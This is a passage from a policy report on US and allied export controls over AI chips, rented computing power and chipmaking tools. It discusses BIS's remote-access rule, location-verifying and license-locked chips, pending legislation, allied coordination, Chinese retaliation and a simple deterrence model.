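The transition period therefore helps the largest tenants, which are the most important to restrict. A tenant with 32,500 chips can start a 10^26-operation training run on the day of publication, finish it as the 90 days end and transfer the weights to its home country. A tenant with 1,000 chips can't finish a run of that size in time, and it can avoid the license requirement by giving up about a quarter of its chips. BIS could have given the largest tenants less time, though their contracts are also the hardest to end.

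Tenants below the threshold can still pose a risk. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 750 H100s could supply in about five months. The same 750 chips could run around 30 copies of Kimi K3, since each copy needs at least 20 H100s just to hold the weights. Although the threshold is low for a rule about training leading models, it's too high to stop someone from running a dangerous model that already exists.

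### How long the gap stayed open

BIS restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Its limit on renting them took effect just over four years later, and existing renters have three more months.

Officials had known about the problem for much of that time. The October 2023 chip rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't mention renting computing power, which BIS had advised wasn't an export. Companies built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

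In May 2025 BIS warned companies that renting out chips to train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning did not limit ordinary commercial training. In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on selling some chips to China, but required the buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (BIS 2026).

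The House passed the Remote Access Security Act that same month. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Senate didn't pass it. On 31 May BIS confirmed that its chip restrictions apply to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Wise (2026), but this didn't settle the status of rented chips.

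The administration was drafting the rule by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Even if the work began only then, writing the rule took at least eleven weeks. That is slow in an emergency, but it is a small part of the four years, most of which passed before anyone decided to act.

Departments were still arguing when the rule came out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, issued it, but the bureau credited the text to other agencies. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented in a South China Morning Post report, which UA.News summarizes in *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. The report links the distancing to a public dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over Megaspeed. Bessent said the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted to blacklist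 the company for months, and Trump said Lutnick might have held back to avoid a confrontation with China.

How much the delay mattered depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power available to them, including rented chips, is nearly a million H100 equivalents higher than Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power inside China. The estimates used different methods, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that renting may provide about a third of the total.

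### The doubt about BIS's authority

The 2018 export control law covers goods, software and technology that someone exports, re-exports or transfers. It may not cover renting out a chip, which is a service that leaves the chip in place. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority for every part of the rule. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, adds to the doubt.

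BIS has a strong case for requiring a license when an American supplier is about to ship chips to a data center with a large Chinese tenant, because there is an export to license. Its case is weaker when a foreign operator that imported nothing takes on a new tenant. The rule treats that change of use as a transfer, which a court might not accept. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licenses for existing tenants would lift.

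A legal challenge would be slow, and foreign operators have a strong reason not to bring one because they will also want Nvidia's next chips. The legal doubt matters more for an emergency order, since a provider that would lose a large customer might keep serving it during the dispute. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt, but it isn't among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to this year's defense bill. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

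### Checking where a chip is

Once a company owns its chips, no provider can close its account. Several proposals would build a similar kind of control into the chip.

Location verification is the simplest option. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

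Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research. The paper cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could answer the questions.

An owner can defeat the check by taking the chip offline. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the check would still help, because BIS could concentrate on the chips that had stopped responding. Faking a location is harder, especially for thousands of chips at once.

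Location checks would help find smuggled chips, but they wouldn't stop anyone from using them. They also wouldn't prevent renting, because a chip in Malaysia that a laboratory in Beijing rents remotely is still in its approved location.

### Chips that need a renewed license

A more powerful proposal would make each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital license. The government or the manufacturer could then cut off an owner by not sending the next license. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid license drops to 1% of its normal speed. Another version would scatter thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which disables an essential part when its license runs out. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

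The delay depends on the length of the license. If a license lasts 30 days and the government decides to act at a random moment, the chip keeps working for 15 more days on average and 30 at most. The last column of the table gives the number of H100s that could finish a 10^26 run within the longest delay, again at 40% of top speed.

| License lasts | Average wait | Longest wait | H100s needed to finish the run in time |
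|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 418,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 97,500 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 32,500 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 8,000 |

A shorter license lets the government cut off chips sooner but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If a broken connection or a fault at the licensing office prevents the renewal of a seven-day license, a hospital's system could stop within a week. Some designs limit the number of operations instead of days. An owner could then save up operations by running the chips less, and a cutoff would take effect only when the saved operations ran out.

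Nobody has built a chip like this that is secure enough to use against a hostile government. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Burga is more optimistic, and in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress suggests letting companies in less trusted countries import more chips without a license if the chips have security features. Under the draft text, location checks would qualify 60 days after publication, and features that slow down misused chips would qualify after ten months. The November rule removed the license exception that Burga wanted to amend, but BIS could still use the idea when it considers license applications for Malaysia or Thailand.

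### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have ended up in the wrong country. It would not require chips that switch themselves off. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

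The bill would also let the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could require chips to have a way of verifying their location, or it could require only periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back for the day. That seems right, and it makes the department's choice of method more important than the bill's deadline.

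The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it publicly. Their answer is consistent with Ansari's rating of the technology.

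The Chip Security Act isn't law yet. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. If the president signs it in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

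### Security flaws, distrust and old chips

Any lock on a chip can have flaws. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure areas of Intel's processors, which rely on similar ideas, and a government that owns the chips can take them apart in a laboratory. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, since nobody can promise an unbreakable one. Evidence of tampering would be enough if inspectors could visit, but much less useful for smuggled chips in a military data center. A remote cutoff also creates a new danger, because someone who stole the license-signing keys might be able to shut down chips around the world.

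Foreign buyers may not want a chip that the US government can turn off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Friendly governments could also worry that a cutoff would disrupt their hospitals and banks. Requiring several governments to approve any cutoff might reassure them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail, and getting approval would add to the delay that the technology was meant to remove.

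Chips already in use are harder to restrict. Owners could add location checks to an H100 with new software, but a smuggler has no reason to install it, and software alone can't give an old chip a secure lock. If every new chip had a secure lock and the world's total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the older chips would provide only 9% of it after two years. They would still be enough to repeat what laboratories can do today. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's AI computing power could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days.

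## Coordination among allied governments

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any ally's help, because an American company ran both models. It can't restrict chips as easily. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. A laboratory may rent the finished chips in Malaysia. If the US restricts something that an ally also sells, Chinese customers can buy it from the ally instead.

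### Which allies matter for which item

The harm one slow government can do depends on whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China by itself. It has restricted them since 2019. But ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both make immersion lithography machines, the previous generation, so a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would send some orders to Nikon. Many countries have data centers suitable for renting out computing power, and a laboratory needs only one country that will let it rent.

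| Item | Allies that matter most | What happens if one acts late |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | China can buy them until the Dutch government acts |
| Immersion lithography machines | Netherlands and Japan | Orders move to the other country's supplier |
| Other advanced chipmaking tools | Japan and the Netherlands, alongside the United States | American companies lose sales and China still gets tools |
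| Advanced AI processors | Taiwan | Front companies can order chips from Taiwanese factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Chinese chip designers stockpile it |
| Rented computing power | Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts | Laboratories rent what they can't import |

Delays in restricting chipmaking tools do the most lasting damage. But the tools need maintenance, so an ally that missed the chance to block a machine's sale could still make it less useful by stopping repairs and software updates. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

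Host countries have mostly regulated chips that leave their territory. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The requirement makes smuggling through Malaysia riskier, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Johor, because those chips stay in the country.

### Chipmaking tools for China, 2022–2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced American chipmaking tools to China. Japan and the Netherlands took most of a year to follow. The table shows the number of days elapsed since the American rules.

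| Step | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a three-way deal | 27 January 2023 (112 days) | 27 January 2023 (112 days) |
| Government announces its plans | 8 March (152 days) | 31 March (175 days) |
| Government publishes the final rule | 30 June (266 days) | 23 May (228 days) |
| Rule takes effect | 1 September (329 days) | 23 July (289 days) |

Exporters in each country had about two months' notice, only a fifth of the total delay. Governments took the rest of the time to reach a deal and write the rules. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chipmaking tools, importing $5 billion worth in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study for the think tank CSIS (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

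The allied rules were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, as the American rules stop Americans. The deal included no blacklist of companies and no controls aimed at China's own makers of chipmaking tools. Japan didn't adopt a presumption that export licenses would be denied.

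### Goods for Russia, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States restricted exports of chips and other technology to Russia the same day. The European Union adopted similar restrictions on 25 February. Britain's took effect on 1 March, Japan's on 18 March and South Korea's on 26 March. By early April, 37 countries had joined the United States in restricting these exports.

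The coalition formed more slowly than those dates suggest, because American officials had begun sharing intelligence about an invasion the previous November and spent the winter agreeing on measures with their allies. Even counting from November, most of the coalition was in place within about four months, less than half the time two governments needed for chipmaking tools.

Part of the difference was that European governments didn't need persuading that an invasion of a neighboring country was dangerous. Former American officials have said that allies often didn't understand why Washington wanted its China controls or how those controls would protect anyone else. Europeans still worry more about Russia than about China, according to an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*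 (2026).

Controls on Russia also put much less trade at risk than controls on China. Russia bought under 0.1% of the world's chips, so chipmakers lost almost nothing by leaving. China bought about half of the chipmaking tools that Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. Roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2022, though that includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products there.

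The law also mattered, but less, because some legal obstacles disappeared once governments wanted to act. The EU only had to amend its 2014 sanctions regulation against Russia, while it had nothing similar for Chinese chipmakers. But allied officials told Allen and Goldston that, after the invasion, they had used existing powers for measures they had previously thought would need new laws.

South Korea makes the comparison easier because the same government made each decision. It stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, but joined within about a month of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2025, it still hadn't joined Japan and the Netherlands in restricting advanced chip technology beyond the international lists. The size of the threat and how much South Korea stood to lose by acting seem to explain these different responses better than its legal powers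 do.

A dangerous AI capability could resemble either case. If AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries, those governments would share a threat, as they did in 2022. A classified test result from an American laboratory would be much less persuasive, especially if allied testers couldn't repeat it. Either way, the chip trade with China would be at stake. Of the things that helped in 2022, preparation is the easiest for governments to arrange. They can agree in advance on draft rules and on the evidence that would trigger them.

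The coalition adopted its restrictions on Russia quickly, but they were slow to work. Russia went on getting Western chips through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and coalition members spent the next few years closing those routes.

### What allied law allows

Allen and Goldston compared the export laws of the main chip-producing allies. The table adds Britain and a later change in Taiwan to their findings.

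| Government | Can it restrict a new item by itself? | Can it blacklist a foreign company? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, it leaves this to member states | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity |
| Netherlands | Yes | Only through EU sanctions |
| Germany | Yes | Only through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Only alongside other countries | Only under UN sanctions |
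| Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Mainly through sanctions |

Most of these governments can restrict a chip or tool without waiting for anyone else. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the European Commission and the other members but doesn't need their permission. The Netherlands used this power for its 2023 rule, and Germany added chipmaking equipment to its own national list in July 2024. Japan relied on a foreign trade law from 1949.

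South Korea's law used to allow only export controls that the established international groups had agreed on. In August 2024 the country amended the law to include "equivalent" cooperation among countries, which could cover a smaller deal like the one with Japan and the Netherlands. A separate law on industrial secrets requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 listed technologies.

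These governments can also act faster than they did in 2023. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced a license requirement for some older immersion lithography machines that took effect the next day. This was an easy case because ASML already needed American licenses to sell the same machines to advanced Chinese factories, but it shows that Dutch law doesn't require two months' notice. Japan normally takes public comments for 30 days but can skip this when a rule is urgent. British ministers can change the control list by order. By convention they allow 21 days before the order takes effect, but they can shorten that in an emergency.

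The closest European equivalent of an is-informed letter is the "catch-all" control. A national authority can notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Japan has a similar power. These powers are narrower than they sound, because no ally in the study has adopted the argument BIS has made since October 2022 that helping to make advanced chips in China could support weapons of mass destruction.

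If Larkfield, the invented developer, were based in Paris, France could write to the company under the catch-all control or add the model to its national list. European law treats sending software abroad electronically as an export, so a French order could cover the model's weights. As in the United States, it is unclear whether the order would also cover foreigners who only use the hosted model. Because the EU's rules mostly apply to goods leaving the EU, Larkfield's German and Italian customers would probably keep their access.

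None of these governments can restrict goods that foreigners make abroad, as the United States can under its foreign direct product rule. This limit mattered after July 2019, when Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licenses didn't apply.

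Most allies don't restrict sales to China as a whole. Dutch policy is officially neutral between countries, and German officials say they could single out one country only through sanctions. Taiwan is a partial exception. It restricts 12 categories of chipmaking equipment going to China, and in June 2025 it blacklisted Huawei and SMIC.

A government also needs staff to enforce its rules. Allen and Goldston note that the United States gave BIS $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export office for 2025. If BIS struggles to check where chips go, most allied agencies will find it harder.

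### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where governments agree on controls of this kind, is too slow for an emergency. It dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The members keep a common list of weapons and dual-use items, and each applies it through its own law.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires every member's agreement, and members can usually add items only once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that the process can take up to three years, even under favorable conditions. Hacking ability that appears in a closed model reaches open models in about six months, so a Wassenaar listing could come more than two years after anyone could download a model with equivalent ability.

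Russia can block any proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the European Commission says Russia has already blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The arrangement's founding document also rules out measures against a particular state or group of states, so the members couldn't agree to restrict only China even if Russia left. Taiwan isn't a member, although it copies the arrangement's control lists into its own law.

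The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee whose members were all American allies and mostly agreed that the Soviet bloc was the target of the controls. Any COCOM member could veto another's sale of a listed item. Even so, American intelligence found in 1987 that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for its submarine program, and Japan tightened its export law only after this discovery.

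Since 2022, like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have avoided Russia's veto by adopting the same controls separately, an approach policy writers call "Wassenaar minus one". In 2024 Britain, France, Spain, Japan, the Netherlands and others added similar items to their national lists, including quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. BIS published its own version that September and rewarded countries for joining by letting those with equivalent controls receive most of the items without a license. But each government still writes its own rule on its own schedule, and in this case the schedules differed by months.

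### Extending American law to allied companies

The United States can shorten the wait for allied controls by applying the foreign direct product rule to companies in allied countries. It can also threaten to apply the rule and exempt countries that adopt similar controls.

The export controls that the United States imposed on Russia in February 2022 covered many foreign goods made with American technology, but exempted 32 countries that had adopted similar restrictions or promised to. South Korea wasn't among them, so its companies would have needed to apply to Washington for licenses. Seoul secured an exemption on 4 March, eight days after the invasion of Ukraine.

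In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools containing any American chip. The rule also counts chips made with American machines, so Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip in the world qualifies. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea. South Korean toolmakers and memory makers therefore needed American licenses for some sales to China that South Korean law still allowed.

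The rule lets Washington impose a restriction within days, but the restriction's effect still depends on foreign companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made parts in one of Huawei's AI chips. According to press reports, a Chinese design company had ordered the parts and passed them to Huawei. American officials can't easily investigate a foreign factory's customers without help from the factory's government, which has less reason to cooperate if it resents the rule.

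Companies can also respond by avoiding American parts and equipment. That is hard today because they would have to replace machines and software from several suppliers at once. But each new use of the rule gives them more reason to try, and Chinese customers are willing to pay for products that the US government can't block.

### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would give allies 150 days to adopt controls on chipmaking tools as strict as the American ones. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their companies.

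Under the bill as introduced in April, officials would start talks with allies immediately and list the equipment and Chinese factories that matter within 60 days. After 90 days they would tell Congress which allies hadn't acted. On day 150 they would either certify that every supplier country had acted or name those that hadn't. They could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension.

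The longest wait would be 240 days, a modest gain at 49 days shorter than Japan's in 2023 and 89 days shorter than the Netherlands'. The drafters recognized that the extra time could allow stockpiling, so officials who wanted the extension would have to explain to Congress what they had done to prevent it.

An amendment to the bill has since removed a China-wide ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. That left immersion lithography machines as the only tools the bill would ban by name for all of China. The bill would also block equipment and servicing for SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. ChinaTalk considers the servicing ban the critical part, because it would affect machines Chinese factories already have.

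The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a US bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools, but it isn't law yet. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that on 12 November 2026 the chairmen of three House committees called for adding it to the annual defense bill, and that on 25 November a lead sponsor's office said it expected this to happen. The same day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was focused on making sure the bill didn't pass.

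The Dutch government told Politico that the US MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, and it argues that each country should decide its own security policy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill could also put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk (IO+, 2026, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the restrictions would make China develop competing machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, though Chinese toolmakers would gain customers.

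European critics have a stronger complaint, which is that American policy is inconsistent. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to large Chinese companies in May 2026, and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objects that Washington wants to block sales of European chipmaking machines while American firms sell AI chips. Supporters of the bill could reply that a machine helps China make chips for many years, while a chip only adds to its current stock. But it is hard for the United States to ask the Netherlands to give up sales for security when it doesn't ask the same of Nvidia.

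Even if the MATCH Act passes, it would help little in the weeks after a new danger appears, because it covers only chipmaking tools. Congress could apply the same design to AI chips or rented computing power, but with a much shorter deadline.

### Chinese retaliation

Allies also hesitate because China can retaliate, often faster than they can coordinate. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its final rule on chipmaking tools, China announced license requirements for exporting gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States issued new chip rules, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

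China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines, missiles and factory machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for the magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to every country, so America's allies suffered from a dispute they hadn't started. Within about two months, carmakers or their suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States had stopped some production because they ran out of magnets.

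China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons, and a 2024 regulation lets it restrict foreign goods made with Chinese technology, much as the American rule does. In October 2025 it announced that it would use this power on products containing small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended the measure for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale.

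Such pressure worked quickly on the Netherlands in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the company's chips. The chips are cheap and simple, but almost every car needs them, and European carmakers warned that they would soon have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after 50 days.

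A minister asked to restrict ASML next month would remember that case, even though it wasn't about AI. Retaliation would hurt Dutch companies within weeks, while every ally would benefit over several years from China having slightly fewer advanced chips. Each government therefore has good reason to let another act first.

Allies can reduce this pressure only before an emergency. China cut off rare earth shipments to Japan for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over more than a decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to around 60%. A stockpile is quicker to build than a mine, and a six-month supply would at least let an ally keep a restriction in place while it negotiated.

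### How allies reacted to the June 2026 order

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) points out that France, Britain, Germany and Japan all counted as foreigners to keep out. Read literally, the order also covered the British testers who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

Allied countries lost a defensive tool as well as a commercial product, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to organizations in more than fifteen countries. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those countries.

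The European Commission's first response was mild. It agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Its spokesman also called the order a reason for Europe to become more independent in technology.

National politicians were much blunter. Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister who is running for president, described Anthropic as America's Strait of Hormuz (Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*). Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said that a foreign government had turned off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). French party leaders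 from the far left to the far right wanted more investment in French or European AI.

The order came three days before a G7 summit in France. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognized the danger of such models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns.

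Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Jucan (2026), in *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI*, reports that on 16 June the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced more than €650 million for it and the end of a contract with the American data company Palantir. European distrust of American technology companies was already growing before the June order, and the Commission had already announced plans for computing centers and a European cloud industry, so the order does not account for all of this.

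Companies selling alternatives to American AI also made their case at the summit. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral argued that countries outside the United States most needed control over their AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said that depending on a few American giants harmed allies' economies and sovereignty. Both men had products to sell, but their argument is sound, if incomplete. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry that has downloaded one doesn't need to worry that a US government order will cut off its access to that model.

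Chinese open models offer the same security and are more capable. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best of them can do most of what Fable 5 does, and describes them as a supply that export controls can't reach. The order made open models more attractive by showing allies that they can lose access to a hosted model overnight. If allied companies switch to open models, a later American order will cut off fewer of the people it is aimed at.

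To avoid a repeat, G7 delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under which approved countries or companies would keep access to leading American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks. The summit ended without an agreement, and Washington turned down a separate request for a bilateral exemption.

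Vetting foreign hospitals, banks and testers in advance would make the next restriction less harmful and easier to impose. An order could exempt them from the start, so their governments would have less reason to oppose it. But each approved partner would also be another place from which someone could misuse the model, as American officials feared when Anthropic added a South Korean telecommunications firm to its Mythos list.

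On 1 July, when Fable 5 returned, the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no working access to Mythos, despite an earlier invitation from Anthropic (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). Relations between European and American cyber specialists seem to have survived better than those between politicians. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between their agencies remained strong after years of joint operations and shared intelligence. In an emergency, those agencies could warn one another within hours, even if their governments needed months to agree on a restriction.

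## Staging, delay and deterrence

Getting allies to agree can take months, as can a court case or a trade negotiation. Such a delay weakens deterrence more if a potential target cares little about losses that are months away, or doubts that the restriction will come and last.

### What delay is worth to a target

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to release a dangerous model. If it goes ahead, a government will cut off its chip supply with probability *q*. The cutoff will begin *T* years later and cost the laboratory *c* a year from then on. The laboratory discounts future losses at a yearly rate *r*, so a loss counts for less the later it comes. The threat's present cost to the laboratory is

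q · c · e^(−rT) / r.

Suppose a laboratory faces a 50% chance of a cutoff that would cost it $1 billion a year, and it discounts future costs at a rate of 1 per year. The present cost is about $389 million if the laboratory expects the cutoff in three months, and less than half that, $184 million, if it expects the cutoff in a year.

A discount rate of 1 is extreme, because it means that losing $1 billion a year from now is only as bad as losing $368 million today. A startup that is running out of money might have a rate that high, as might a laboratory that thinks the next twelve months will settle who leads in AI. A government that plans over decades might have a rate closer to 0.1. At that rate, the present cost is $4.9 billion for a cutoff in three months and $4.5 billion for one in a year, so the extra nine months reduce the deterrent by only 7%.

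But a target can also use the time to stockpile chips, find another supplier or switch to an open model. If each year of warning reduces the yearly cost at a rate *p*, e^(−rT) becomes e^(−(r+p)T). The table shows the present cost as a share of the cost of an immediate cutoff.

| Target | Cutoff after 3 months | Cutoff after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient (r = 1), can't prepare | 78% | 37% |
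| Impatient (r = 1), prepares (p = 1) | 61% | 14% |
| Patient (r = 0.1), can't prepare | 98% | 90% |
| Patient (r = 0.1), prepares (p = 1) | 76% | 33% |

For the patient target, almost all the harm from delay comes from preparation. The table somewhat overstates this harm, because stockpiling costs money and so adds to the target's cost of going ahead. How fast a target can prepare also depends on what the government restricts. Chips and chipmaking tools are easy to store, but a customer can't store access to a hosted model and can only collect its answers or move to a competitor.

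### When certainty matters more than speed

Halving the probability of a cutoff halves the present value of the target's expected loss. A delay of about eight months has the same effect on an impatient target that can't prepare. For a patient target that can't prepare, the delay would have to be almost seven years, but if that target prepares at the rate in the table, seven and a half months is enough.

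Officials may therefore do better to spend time making a threat believable. If they spent three more months getting several agencies or allies to commit, and this raised the probability from 40% to 80%, the present cost would rise for all four targets, by about a fifth even for the impatient target that prepares. This applies only to deterrence, since a capability can spread just as easily in the meantime.

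The formula applies to a permanent restriction. If the target expects the government to lift the restriction after a year on average, the *r* in the denominator becomes *r* + 1. With a 50% chance of a cutoff in three months, the impatient laboratory's present cost then falls by half, from $389 million to $195 million, and the patient one's falls by 91%, from $4.9 billion to $443 million. Doubts about whether a restriction will last therefore matter most to the targets that plan furthest ahead, which probably include the Chinese government.

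Deterrence also requires that the risk of restriction depend on what the target does. A Chinese laboratory might think it has an 80% chance of losing its chips even if it withholds a dangerous model, and a 90% chance if it publishes the model. Only the extra ten percentage points would then discourage it from publishing. Even a severe and certain restriction deters nobody if the target expects it either way.

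### Threats and imposed sanctions

Governments have restricted AI too few times for anyone to test such a model on AI cases. The closest large body of evidence is on economic sanctions, in which one country limits trade or finance with another to change the other country's policy.

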